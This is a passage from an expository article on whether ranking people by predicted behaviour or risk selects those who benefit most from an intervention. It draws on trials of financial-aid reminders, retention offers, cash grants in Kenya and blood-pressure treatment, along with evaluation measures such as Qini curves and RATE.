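Suppose the highest score is 70% and the intervention raises nobody's chance of acting by more than 1 percentage point. The top scorer's odds of acting are $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. The intervention multiplies them by $(1.01/0.99)^2 = 1.041$, which makes them 2.43 and raises the chance of acting to 70.8%. That leaves a 29.2% chance of not acting, so the cutoff score must be below about 29%. Fernández-Loría and Loría took these figures from advertising data in which the top 1% of consumers begins at a score of 16%. Selecting that 1% therefore satisfies the rule, although a cutoff of 50%,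 which only a few people exceed, would be too high.

A cutoff above $c$ wrongly leaves out anyone whose score lies between $c$ and the cutoff. A small population may have nobody in that range, in which case the selection is still correct.

For an action that most people take, the organisation starts from the bottom of the list, and the check uses the lowest score instead of the highest. Ranking from low to high is correct if the lowest score is above $(1 - b)/2$. A smaller $b$ makes the check harder to satisfy, so the cautious choice is now a value that the largest benefit is sure to reach. An organisation that has no idea how large that benefit is can set $b$ to zero, which puts the threshold at 50%. A subscription company therefore satisfies the check whenever every customer has more than a 50% chance of staying. If the lowest chance is 30%, the company can still select correctly by sending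 its offer to everyone with less than a 70% chance of staying, or to a larger group. Sending it only to customers below 40% could leave out people who would benefit more.

None of this tests the model itself, because the check assumes that the push is positive and equal for everyone, that utilities have the right distribution and that the predictions are accurate. Fernández-Loría and Loría intend the check for organisations that cannot estimate effects and would otherwise choose people at random, so they ask only whether the score is likely to do better than random choice. Even by that standard, the assumption of an equal push needs more scrutiny than the range of scores.

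### When the push varies between people

A discount is worth more to some customers than to others, and a text message is useless to a student who never reads texts. Suppose one consumer has a 4.7% chance of buying a product without an advert and another has an 11.9% chance. If the advert raises the log-odds of buying by 0.5 for both, their chances rise by 2.8 and 6.3 percentage points, and the score ranks them correctly. But if it raises the less interested consumer's log-odds by 1 instead, that person's chance rises by 7.2 points and the score ranks the two in the wrong order.

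Fernández-Loría and Loría simulate a population in which the push varies from person to person. Average utility has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical person has about a 5% chance of acting. The push has a mean of 0.5, and they vary its standard deviation and its correlation with utility. The score remains closely related to benefit when the push varies little, whatever the correlation. The two also remain closely related when the push varies a lot but is highly correlated with utility, because the people nearest the threshold then tend to get the strongest push. The relationship is weak when the push varies a lot and is only weakly correlated with utility.

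In a rough calculation with their settings, if the push is unrelated to utility and has a standard deviation of 0.1, the score orders roughly nine pairs in ten correctly. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that falls to about two pairs in three.

How often a push varies independently of the baseline is partly an empirical question. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, use the term "pure effect modifier" for a trait that changes how well a treatment works but is unrelated to the patient's risk without it. A baseline prediction contains no information about such a trait. They expect pure effect modifiers to be rare in medicine but do not test this.

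In medicine, a push that varies with the baseline can remove the peak. Philipona and colleagues imagine a treatment that halves everyone's risk of a bad outcome. It lowers a 10% risk by 5 percentage points, a 50% risk by 25, and a 90% risk by 45. Benefit rises steadily with risk, so doctors should treat the highest-risk patients first. When Philipona and colleagues fit a model that assumes a constant push, it wrongly predicts the largest benefits for patients at medium risk and very small ones for patients at high risk.

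The threshold model can describe the same treatment if the push grows with the risk. Halving a 10% risk takes a push of about 0.75, halving a 50% risk takes 1.1, and halving a 90% risk takes 2.4. Philipona and colleagues think that the push often varies in clinical treatments. A hospital that applied the range check to such a treatment might therefore reject a correct ranking.

Cook County, Illinois, for a time used predictions of missed court dates and new crimes to recommend which defendants should have supervision before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more among higher-risk defendants, which supports starting with them. But they estimate larger effects for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others at similar levels of risk. Ranking by risk may therefore put defendants in roughly the right order within each group but the wrong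 order across groups. Ranking by estimated effect would change who gets supervision, which raises questions of fairness as well as efficiency, because supervision can mean electronic monitoring as well as support. Liu and colleagues consider their analysis too preliminary to settle the policy.

### Why retention offers are harder to target than adverts

People who already like a product probably find an advert for it more appealing, and may also value a discount on it more. So in both advertising and retention, the push is likely to be stronger for people already inclined to act. Fernández-Loría and Loría point out that this helps advertisers but hurts retention teams. The next table compares a constant push of 0.5 with a push that is 0.25 for the less inclined person and 1 for the more inclined one.

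| Person | Chance of acting without the push | Benefit with a constant push | Benefit when the push grows with inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less interested consumer | 4.7% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| More interested consumer | 11.9% | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Likely leaver | 88.1% | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Loyal customer | 95.3% | 1.8 | 2.9 |

For the advertiser, the more interested consumer is closer to the threshold and also gets the stronger push, so both factors favour targeting that consumer first. For the retention team, the likely leaver is closer to the threshold, but the loyal customer gets the stronger push. In this example the difference in push matters more, so the team should start with the loyal customer, although teams usually start with the likely leaver. The usual order would be correct if the difference in push were small enough.

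Evidence from practice fits this account. Fernández-Loría and Loría cite an advertising study by Stitelman and others, in which adverts aimed at prospective new customers had a 40% larger effect than those aimed at the general population. For people who had bought before, the effect was up to 100% larger. They also quote Radcliffe and Surry, who promote models that estimate effects directly but acknowledge that in retail the biggest spenders often respond most to direct marketing, so ordinary predictions can rank customers well. According to Radcliffe and Surry, effect models tend to offer a greater advantage in retention than in advertising. Ascarza's trials of retention programmes, which a later section describes, also found that the customers at highest risk of leaving were not always the best targets.

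### Interventions that put some people off

The calculations so far mostly assume that the intervention makes people more likely to act. If it makes them less likely to act, ranking by score can be worse than choosing people at random. If a badly judged advert gives the two consumers with scores of 4.7% and 11.9% a push of −0.5 each, their chances of buying fall by 1.8 and 4.3 percentage points. An advertiser who starts at the top of the list therefore starts with the consumer whose chance of buying falls most.

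Ranking people by their predicted behaviour can fail when the intervention helps with some people and backfires with others, even if its average effect is positive. Fernández-Loría and Loría give the example of a message meant to encourage people to vote. Its effect may depend more on whether the message suits people's party than on how likely they are to vote. Likely voters from both parties would then have similar scores, although the message might encourage some of them and discourage others.

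A strong correlation between push and utility does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the push in the simulation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and rises exactly in line with utility. About 16% of people then have a negative push. Someone with a 0.7% chance of acting loses about 0.26 percentage points, while someone with a 0.25% chance loses only about 0.16, because their chance was lower to begin with. The score ranks the first person higher even though the intervention harms that person more. These losses are tiny when the action is rare, but they can be large in retention, where customers usually start with a high chance of staying that can fall much further.

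Retention teams are likely to drive away some of the customers they contact first, those with the highest predicted chance of leaving. *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, a white paper on mobile telephony by Stochastic Solutions, explains that these customers are often dissatisfied and stay mainly out of lethargy. A call or letter meant to keep them can prompt them to leave. Stochastic Solutions promotes effect models as the remedy, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible.

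Sapru (2025), in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting*, describes a subscription service that had been messaging every customer with a retention score below 0.391. In a randomised experiment, customers with very low retention scores responded negatively to the messages. Sapru suggests they may have found the messages intrusive, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Suppose a message gives a push of −0.3 to a dissatisfied customer with a 60% chance of staying, and a push of 0.5 to a loyal customer with a 95.3% chance. The dissatisfied customer's chance of staying falls by 7.4 points, while the loyal customer's rises by 1.8. A retention team that ranked customers by risk of leaving would contact the dissatisfied customer first.

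## How to test a ranking when no individual's true benefit is seen

The retention team and the college can't check their rankings person by person, because a benefit is the difference between two outcomes and they see only one of them for each customer or student. So they can't calculate Kendall's coefficient, however large the trial. But a randomised trial can measure the average benefit of groups, and those averages are enough to test a score.

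The college must define the group using only facts from before the trial. Drawing lots then makes the group's reminded and unreminded members alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the difference between their filing rates is an unbiased estimate of the group's benefit. The top half of a list sorted by score is a valid group, because the score depends only on earlier facts. The college can't use students who opened the message as a group, because the unreminded students had no message to open.

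Suppose the college has scores for 400 students and reminds half of them at random, with these results.

| Half of the list | Reminded students who filed | Unreminded students who filed | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points |
| Bottom | 35 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 5 points |

### Average effects in sorted groups

The figures in the last column are called "sorted group average treatment effects" in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2017). That paper sorts people by an estimate of benefit, but *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (Imai and Li, 2022) proves that the method is valid for any score, even one never meant to estimate an effect. The college can therefore use the method to test a baseline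 prediction.

If a score orders everyone correctly, average benefit cannot fall from one score group to the next higher one. A fall too large to be chance is evidence against the ordering, and Imai and Li provide a statistical test for it. Passing this test means little in a small trial, because the starting assumption is that the order is right, and a small trial may have too little data to contradict it. Imai and Li also provide a test of whether all the groups benefit equally, which is more useful to a college that wants evidence in favour of its score.

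Group averages hide variation within the groups. The average benefit of 20 points in the top half could mean 20 points for every kind of student there, or 40 for the first quarter of the list and nothing for the second. Using four groups instead of two would help tell these cases apart, but the standard error of each estimate would rise from just under 7 points to just under 10.

### Gain curves and Qini curves

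A gain curve shows how the total benefit grows as the college works down the list. For the top $k$ students, the estimated gain is

$$f(k) = k\left[\bar Y_T(k) - \bar Y_C(k)\right],$$

where $\bar Y_T(k)$ and $\bar Y_C(k)$ are the filing rates among the reminded and unreminded students in the top $k$. Reminding the top 200 would produce $200 \times 0.20 = 40$ extra filers. Reminding all 400 would produce 50, because the overall rates are 47.5% and 35%. The top half therefore captures 80% of the total gain, while a random half would capture 50%. Athey and colleagues estimated a figure of 68% for the half of their students with the highest estimated benefits.

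The slope of the curve is the average benefit of the next people on the list. *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of home blood pressure monitoring, interprets a flat stretch as patients whose outcome the programme does not change and a falling stretch as patients it harms. A flat stretch could also contain equal numbers of people helped and harmed. A rising stretch does not mean that the ranking beats random choice there. In the example, the curve still rises in the bottom half, but those 200 students add only 10 filers, while a random 200 would add 25.

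The Qini curve makes that comparison. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) defines the curve as the gain from following the ranking minus the gain from treating the same share of people at random. In the example, it reaches $40 - 25 = 15$ extra filers at the halfway point. With straight lines between the known points, the curve is a triangle with an average height of 7.5 filers, or 1.9 per 100 students. This average height equals the area under the curve when the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, and it measures the ranking's average advantage over random treatment across all possible budgets.

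The area averages over all budgets, so it can mislead a college, which has only one. Suppose benefit is highest in the middle of the list and falls equally towards both ends, as it can when scores extend past the point where benefit peaks. The area is then zero, but the ranking does worse than a lottery if the college can remind 30% of students and better if it can remind 70%.

The Qini area can also be unreliable when the outcome is an amount, such as money spent, rather than a yes or no. In *UpliftBench*, Li (2026) tested whether the area favours the more accurate of two models, using partly simulated data on infant health for which the true effects are known. It did so in 52% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance, while a similar measure based on differences between averages did so in 73%. Li found no such gap in two other datasets and could not explain the failure, so it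 is sensible to calculate more than one measure.

### Giving more weight to the top of the list

Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, place the Qini area in a larger family of measures. They start with the difference between the average benefit in the top share $u$ of the list and the average benefit of everyone:

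$$\mathrm{TOC}(u) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{top } u\,] - E[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,].$$

At the halfway point in the example this is $20 - 12.5 = 7.5$ points. A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, combines the differences at all values of $u$:

$$\mathrm{RATE} = \int_0^1 \alpha(u)\,\mathrm{TOC}(u)\,du.$$

Setting $\alpha(u) = u$ gives the Qini area. Setting $\alpha(u) = 1$ gives a measure called AUTOC, which depends much more on the people at the top of the list. For a person at position $t$, where 0 is the top of the list and 1 is the bottom, AUTOC multiplies their benefit by $-\ln t - 1$ and the Qini area multiplies it by $\tfrac12 - t$. (The 2021 text gives the second weight as $-t$, which must be a slip, because a treatment that helped everyone equally would then get a negative result instead of zero.) Someone 1% of the way down the list gets nearly three times as much weight as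 someone 10% down under AUTOC, but only about a fifth more under Qini.

Whether the Qini area or AUTOC is the better choice depends on how many people benefit. Yadlowsky and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials of 400 people for each of three patterns of benefit. The Qini area was better at detecting a good ranking when benefits varied across the whole population, and AUTOC was better when only a tenth of people benefited.

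A RATE near zero can mean that the score is useless, that benefits barely vary (so no score could do well), or that the trial was too small. In two blood-pressure trials with about 13,600 patients in total, Yadlowsky and colleagues could not distinguish any of five rankings from chance.

### The value of a policy

The college may care less about the quality of its list than about how many students will file if it follows a particular rule. Let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if the rule would remind students with features $x$ and 0 if not. For student $i$ in a trial of $n$ students, let $T_i$ be 1 if the trial reminded that student and 0 if not, let $q_i$ be the probability of the assignment the student actually got, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the student filed on time and 0 if not. The estimated filing rate under the rule is

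$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,T_i = \pi(x_i)} \frac{Y_i}{q_i}.$$

This is inverse-probability weighting, which Athey and colleagues use to compare rules. The sum includes only students whose treatment in the trial matched what the rule would have assigned, and dividing by $q_i$ gives them extra weight to represent the rest. For the rule "remind the top half", these are the reminded students in the top half, of whom 60 filed, and the unreminded students in the bottom half, of whom 30 filed. Each had a 50% chance of that assignment and so counts twice, which gives a filing rate of $180/400 = 45\%$. The rate is 35% if nobody is reminded and 47.5% if everyone is, so the rule again achieves 80% of the gain from reminding everyone.

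*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) compares rules that treat the same number of people, so it needs only the average benefit among the people each rule treats. Policy value is more useful when the number treated is not fixed. With a rule such as "treat everyone whose estimated benefit is positive", the result depends on where the estimates cross zero, which no ranking measure takes into account. On data from a job-training experiment, Li found that choosing a model for such a rule by its Qini area was no better than choosing at random. Correcting the cutoff removed 81% of the resulting loss, and the problem disappeared when the budget was fixed.

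The weights can make the estimate very noisy. In the larger of two batches in the 2018 round of the New York experiment, only 10% of students went without the extra reminders, so each of them counts ten times whenever a rule would not send them any. Athey and colleagues reduce the noise by first predicting each student's outcome and then applying the weights only to the prediction errors.

### Why the score needs separate data

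All these calculations assume that the trial's outcomes weren't used to create the score. Suppose reminders have no effect, but a flexible model learns from the trial's 400 students and then ranks the same students. If it has enough features to tell everyone apart, its top group could consist of reminded students who filed and unreminded students who didn't. That group would show a benefit of 100 points. Real models memorise less than this, but when Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated data with no true effect, a standard machine-learning model still predicted sizeable differences between groups.

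A baseline prediction can cause the opposite error if the college fits it to the trial's unreminded students. The model will tend to give high scores to those who happened to file. This raises the filing rate of the unreminded students at the top of the list and makes the benefit there look too small.

The simplest remedy is to fit the score on one part of the data and test it on another. To use every student for both, Athey and colleagues divide their data into ten parts and rank the students in each part with a model fitted on the other nine. This procedure, called cross-fitting, tests ten slightly different scores, so strictly it evaluates the method of making a score rather than any one score. The result also depends on how the data are split, and a researcher could keep splitting until they got the result they wanted. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the split many times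 and report the median result. If each split's interval has 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence level for the final interval falls to 90%.

If the score comes from a published formula or from earlier years' records, the college doesn't need to split the trial data and can test the score on every student in the trial.

### How much data a test needs

The two halves of the list differ in estimated benefit by 15 points. The standard error of that difference is

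$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6(0.4) + 0.4(0.6) + 0.35(0.65) + 0.3(0.7)}{100}} \approx 0.096,$$

or 9.6 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 34. If both halves benefited equally, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, in about 12% of trials. The 80% share of the gain is just as uncertain. Its interval starts at about 42%, which would be worse than a lottery.

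The benefit is nearly three standard errors above zero in the top half and less than one standard error above zero in the bottom half. The trial gives good evidence that reminders help the top half, but it does not establish that they help the top half more than the bottom half.

With the same filing rates, the gap would reach the usual 5% significance threshold with about 630 students. But a new trial of that size would miss a true 15-point gap about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, a college would need about 1,280 students. It would need about 5,100 to have the same chance of detecting a 7.5-point gap.

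Learning a ranking from scratch takes far more students than testing an existing one. Suppose the trial has 1,280 students of 20 equally common kinds, and the college wants to rank the kinds by their estimated benefits. Each kind has 32 reminded and 32 unreminded students, so each estimate has a standard error of about 12 points. If the true benefits of two kinds differ by 5 points, the estimates will put them in the right order only about six times in ten. The college would also need more students to test the new ranking.

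The gap widens as the college uses more features. Halving the error in a group average takes four times as much data. For an entire benefit function, Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a result by Stone that, in the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than $N^{-p/(2p+d)}$, where $N$ is the sample size, $d$ the number of features and $p$ a measure of how smooth the function is. At that rate, with ten features and $p = 1$, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Real benefits may follow simpler patterns, but Sharma and Wilder found that most of the five trials they examined had too little data to estimate accurately how benefits vary. An organisation that already has a plausible proxy and can afford only a small trial should therefore usually use the trial to test the proxy.

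### Measuring rules built on surrogate outcomes

Decision makers sometimes rank people by the effect on a surrogate outcome, such as visits to a website when the goal is sales. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individual Treatment Regimes* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures for such rules. Let $\lambda$ be the share of people the budget covers, $b(X)$ the benefit measured by the outcome that matters, $\pi_S$ the rule that treats people with the largest positive surrogate effects, and $\pi_Y$ the corresponding rule based on $b$.

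- Surrogate regret, $E[b(X)(\pi_Y - \pi_S)]$, is the loss compared with the best rule.
- Surrogate gain, $E[b(X)\,\pi_S]$, is the improvement over treating nobody.
- Surrogate efficiency, $E[b(X)(\pi_S - \lambda)]$, is the improvement over treating a random share $\lambda$.

If the surrogate rule uses its whole budget, surrogate efficiency is simply the height of the Qini curve at $\lambda$.

One of their examples shows why the definitions need to include the budget. To add numbers to it, suppose a trait $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the surrogate effect is $10 + 8X$ points and the true benefit is $10 - 8X$. Both are always positive, so with no budget limit the surrogate rule and the best rule both treat everyone, and regret is zero. If the budget covers half the population, the surrogate rule treats the half that benefits least. It gains 2 points per member of the population, compared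 with 4 for the best rule and 3 for a lottery, so regret is 2 and efficiency is −1.

Xu and colleagues applied the measures to about 25 million records from the advertising company Criteo, where 0.23% of users made a purchase. They tested two surrogates, visiting the website and actually being exposed to the advert, with four learning methods and budgets from 5% to 20%. Efficiency was always positive, ranging from 27 to 56 extra purchases per 100,000 users. Regret ranged from 5 to 20 purchases per 100,000, which they describe as consistently small.

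The regret looks larger when compared with the attainable gain, measured here as the gain from the rule based on purchases. This equals a surrogate rule's gain plus its regret. The surrogate rules achieved 85% to 93% of the attainable gain with a 20% budget, but only 68% to 83% with a 5% budget. The true shortfall may be greater, because the purchase-based rule is estimated from rare events and probably falls short of the best possible rule.

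## Trials that compare ranking by baseline risk with ranking by benefit

Until recently, hardly anyone had used randomised trials to test whether the people at highest risk are also the people who benefit most. The New York experiment on financial-aid reminders tested this for students at both the highest and the lowest risk.

### Reminders for students

The behavioural-science organisation ideas42 and the City University of New York ran the experiment in 2017 and 2018. It involved over 53,000 community-college students who had not renewed their aid by February. Students in the control group got the college's usual emails. The others also got texts and more emails, with messages such as a warning not to miss out on free money or the opening hours of an office that helps with the form. In 2017, half of about 25,000 students got the extra messages, which raised the share who filed by the June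 deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. In 2018, the messages raised it by 12.1 points.

Athey and colleagues compared rankings on the 2017 data, which had the larger control group. They estimated benefits with a causal forest. This machine-learning method repeatedly splits students into groups by their features, choosing the splits that make the estimated effects differ most between groups, and combines the results of thousands of such splits. They used a similar method to predict baseline filing, which is filing without the reminders. They tested each ranking on students whose outcomes were not used to create it. The next table gives the share of the total gain that the college would get by reminding half the students.

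| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to file | under a third |
| Students chosen at random | 50% |
| Students with the highest benefit according to the causal forest | 68% (95% interval 60% to 77%) |
| Students with the highest benefit according to a simple model of the baseline prediction | 75% (95% interval 67% to 84%) |

Starting with the students least likely to file was much worse than a lottery. It raised the overall filing rate from 36.5% to about 38.5%, while the causal forest raised it to 41.2%. The half most likely to file must therefore account for roughly 70% of the gain from reminding everyone. A college that had guessed it should start with that half would have done about as well as one that used the causal forest. But before the experiment it could just as easily have guessed the opposite, as many organisations do.

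Enrolment explains part of this. About 31% of the 2017 students were no longer enrolled by spring, and reminders had less effect on them. But enrolment does not explain all of it, because ranking students by whether they were enrolled still did worse than the simple model.

The choice of ranking mattered little in practice here, because the college could remind everyone. Reminders are cheap, and Athey and colleagues found no sign that they put anyone off. The organisers had also designed the experiment to measure an average effect, so the estimates for particular kinds of student were noisy. When Athey and colleagues sorted students into quarters by estimated benefit, the third quarter appeared to gain slightly more than the top quarter, although the difference was well within the margin of error.

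### Why the simple model won

The hybrid model that captured 75% of the gain uses flexible machine learning to predict the baseline, which is easy to estimate, and a rigid formula for the effect of the reminder, which is hard to estimate. It works in four steps.

1. Use the students who got no reminder to predict each student's chance of filing without one, $\hat f(x)$.
2. Convert that chance to log-odds, $h(x) = \ln\left[\hat f(x)/(1 - \hat f(x))\right]$.
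3. Fit a logistic regression to all the students in the trial, where $T$ is 1 for those who got reminders and 0 for the rest:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{files})}{1 - P(\text{files})} = a + c\,h(x) + \beta T.$$

4. Calculate each student's chance of filing with $T = 1$ and with $T = 0$, and rank students by the difference.

The coefficient $\beta$ is the constant push from the choice model. Suppose $a = 0$, $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. A student with a 10% chance of filing has an estimated benefit of 4.2 percentage points, a student with a 45% chance has 10.0 and a student with a 90% chance has 3.1. Ranking by estimated benefit therefore puts students with mid-range predictions first and those with very low or very high predictions last. The ranking contains no information beyond the baseline prediction, since two students with the same prediction always get the same estimated benefit.

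The formula is probably wrong in detail, but it needs only three numbers from the trial, $a$, $c$ and $\beta$. A causal forest has to estimate from the same trial how the effect varies with age, grades, credits and every other recorded variable. Students' chances of filing differ a great deal, but the benefits differ by only a few points, so the forest's estimates are very noisy. The 95% intervals for the two methods overlap, so the size of the simple model's lead is uncertain.

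A simulation by Athey and colleagues shows when the simple model would lose its lead. They kept the students' real features but simulated the outcomes, changing how much benefits varied. The simple model did better than the forest when benefits varied as much as the forest had estimated, or half as much. When benefits varied twice as much, the forest was better for small budgets and the simple model for large ones. When they varied three times as much, the forest did best. Halving the number of students favoured the simple model further.

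Athey and colleagues also tried a more flexible version that adds the forest's estimates to the regression and lets the push vary from student to student. It did no better on the real data, but in the simulation it came fairly close to the best method at most levels of variation. It would therefore be a reasonable choice for a college that doubts the push is constant.

A college without a trial could use part of this approach. If a reminder raises every student's log-odds of filing by the same amount $\beta$, ranking by benefit means ranking students by how close their log-odds without a reminder are to $-\beta/2$. The college would have to guess $\beta$, but the guess matters little. The student who benefits most has a 47.5% chance of filing without a reminder if $\beta = 0.2$, and a 42.6% chance if $\beta = 0.6$. However, the college could not check whether the effect on log-odds is the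 same for every student.

### The same contest in simulated medical trials

Medical statisticians use a similar hybrid, which they call risk modelling. It first predicts each patient's baseline risk and then estimates how the treatment effect varies with that risk. The alternative, effect modelling, estimates separately how each of the patient's characteristics changes the effect. Both methods predict benefit instead of ranking patients by risk, and risk modelling requires estimating fewer numbers.

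In 2026, Philipona and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated trials with 500, 2,000 or 5,000 patients and six patient characteristics. Their risk model adds the product of risk and treatment to the simple model for the students, so the push can grow or shrink as risk rises. They generated the data from formulas that mostly matched neither method and measured the typical error in the predicted benefit.

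- With 500 patients, risk modelling was more accurate in most scenarios and equally accurate in the rest.
- With 2,000 patients, it was still ahead in most scenarios.
- With 5,000 patients, effect modelling was ahead in about half the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter, but the differences were usually small.

Effect modelling did better in large trials that included a pure effect modifier, which risk modelling cannot detect. With 500 patients, the two methods were about equal even when there was such a modifier. Most clinical trials are smaller, which favours risk modelling in practice. However, Philipona and colleagues measured errors in the estimates rather than in the ranking, and a more accurate estimate can produce a worse selection. In the smallest trials, both methods also tended to underestimate the benefit for high-risk patients, so a hospital that treated everyone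 above a fixed predicted benefit would miss some of these patients.

### Five trials in other fields

The evidence from New York concerns one cheap intervention. Sharma and Wilder reanalysed five trials of quite different interventions. In each, they used the control group to predict how people would fare without the intervention, and counted those predicted to fare worst as the highest risk. They then compared treating the people at highest risk with treating those with the largest estimated benefits.

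| Intervention | People analysed | Outcome | Ranking by estimated benefit, compared with ranking by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | Test scores | Clearly better |
| Job training in the United States | 722 | Income | Better, but within the margin of error |
| Large one-off grants to very poor families in India | 796 | Household spending | No clear difference |
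| Acupuncture for chronic headache | 401 | Headache severity after a year | No clear difference |
| Liquorice gargle before surgery | 236 | Throat pain four hours later | No clear difference |

People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but not in the job-training trial, where benefit was about the same at every level of risk. The estimates were so uncertain that almost none of these trends was statistically significant. Ranking by risk also tended to do better than a lottery, but the difference was within the margin of error in all five trials.

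Ranking by estimated benefit did clearly better only in the largest trial. Sharma and Wilder conclude that most of the trials had too few people, or recorded too little about them, for a model to learn who benefits. To find out what better predictions could achieve, they ran a second comparison in which the benefit score partly used each person's actual outcome. With that score, ranking by benefit did much better than ranking by baseline risk in every trial.

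That second result is much weaker than it sounds. Suppose reminders have no effect, 40% of students file either way, and a coin toss decides who gets a reminder. Sharma and Wilder's method estimates a student's effect by starting with the predicted effect, here zero, and correcting it for the gap between the student's outcome and the predicted 40% chance of filing. With a coin toss, the method adds twice the gap for reminded students and subtracts twice the gap for the others. A reminded student who files therefore gets an estimated effect of $(1 - 0.4)/0.5 = 1.2$, or 120 percentage points, and an unreminded student who doesn't file gets 80. These students make up half the population and fill the top half of the list. If the researcher evaluates the ranking with the same estimates, the top half shows an average benefit of 96 points, when the true benefit is zero.

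Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that no policymaker could have this information, since it includes outcomes from after the decision. They use it to imitate a very accurate model, but such a model would predict only the part of the outcome that people's features determine, while this score also captures luck. The comparison shows only that ranking by benefit would do better if estimates were good enough, which is true by definition, and not how large the advantage would be.

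The same problem affects their finding on confounded estimates. They distorted the data by deleting treated people who seemed to have benefited most and untreated people who seemed to have least to gain from treatment. In the second comparison, ranking by benefit matched or beat ranking by risk even after they had deleted 40% of the people, but the scores still drew on each person's own outcome. In the first comparison, which used only information available in advance, the advantage of ranking by benefit in the Tennessee trial shrank as the distortion increased and eventually disappeared. A school district with only observational records would face the same conditions as the first comparison.

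### Cash grants in Kenya

The charity GiveDirectly gave poor households about $1,000 each, or three-quarters of a typical household's annual spending there, in villages in western Kenya that researchers had selected at random. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, used data on 4,749 eligible households to ask whether the poorest gained most. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sits on its board.

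Haushofer and colleagues used 16 characteristics that poverty programmes commonly record, such as household size and ownership of major assets. From these they predicted how much each household would consume per person without the grant, and how much the grant would raise the household's total consumption. They then compared the half of households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most, with some households belonging to both.

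| Compared with the average eligible household | Poorest half | Half with the largest predicted gains |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the grant | 31% lower | 25% higher |
| Effect of the grant on household consumption | about 20% smaller | about 31% larger |

The effect on consumption was 64% larger in the group chosen for its gains than in the group chosen for its poverty. The differences for assets and income were in the same direction but smaller, at a little under a fifth of the average effect.

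Household size was by far the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were better off per person even without a grant, and they also gained more from one. They tended to have more working-age adults, and Haushofer and colleagues suggest that they can therefore more easily spare someone to start a risky but profitable business. The households that gained most were also more likely to have been refused a loan in the previous year, which suggests that some had opportunities but no money to invest.

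How the two rankings compare depends on the outcome measured. On an index of food security, which used questions such as how often people had skipped meals, the poorest half gained as much as the half chosen for its gains. On total household food spending, the half chosen for its gains gained about twice as much as the poorest half. The index probably measures something closer to food per person, and a fixed grant gives each member of a large household less. An agency that measures benefit per person may therefore get a different ranking from one that measures it per household.

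The study also shows how a crude estimate of benefit can hide the conflict between helping the poorest and helping those who gain most. An ordinary regression can predict a household's consumption with and without the grant and subtract one from the other. If it underestimates a household's consumption without the grant by $100, the household looks $100 poorer than it is and also appears to gain $100 more. Such errors make the poorest households seem to benefit most, even if they don't. When Haushofer and colleagues used an ordinary regression to choose whom to help, it predicted an average effect for its group about two and a half times as large as the causal forest predicted for its own. The actual effect was 20% smaller in the regression's group than in the forest's.

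Only households with thatched roofs were eligible, so these results apply to households that were all fairly poor. The surveys covered roughly two years. The grants also raised spending among neighbours who received nothing, but the study was too small to show whether the size of this effect depends on which kinds of household receive the grants.

### Customers and patients

Companies trying to keep customers face the same choice. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, studied it with two field experiments. A North American membership organisation added a gift to some renewal letters, and a Middle Eastern mobile phone company texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Ascarza used the results to estimate which kinds of customer responded, then compared targeting those customers with targeting those most likely to leave.

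Targeting customers by estimated response rather than by risk reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting those at highest risk made more of them leave. These figures come from the judges' statement in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility* (2023).

A retention campaign can make customers more likely to leave, on average. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a large field experiment in which a company recommended cheaper pricing plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. Ranking customers differently would not have made the campaign a good idea for the typical customer, but ranking them by estimated effect could have identified any customers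 it helped.

Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa compared a "high-risk" with a "high-benefit" approach to treating high blood pressure. *The High-benefit Approach* describes an application to SPRINT, a large trial in which intensive treatment reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by 25% compared with standard treatment. The usual high-risk approach gives priority to people with a systolic pressure of at least 130. The high-benefit approach instead uses a causal forest to estimate how much intensive treatment would help each kind of patient.

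Blood pressure is only one cause of cardiovascular disease, so the usual rule doesn't rank patients by their overall risk. A full risk score would be a fairer comparison. The evidence that effects vary between patients is also weaker here than in the student experiment. The original analysis of SPRINT found no significant differences between demographic groups. A later analysis found that the effect among Black patients depended on whether they lived alone, but searching a trial afterwards for combinations of traits can produce chance findings. The blood-pressure trials that Yadlowsky and colleagues examined were also inconclusive.

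### Where the choice model fits

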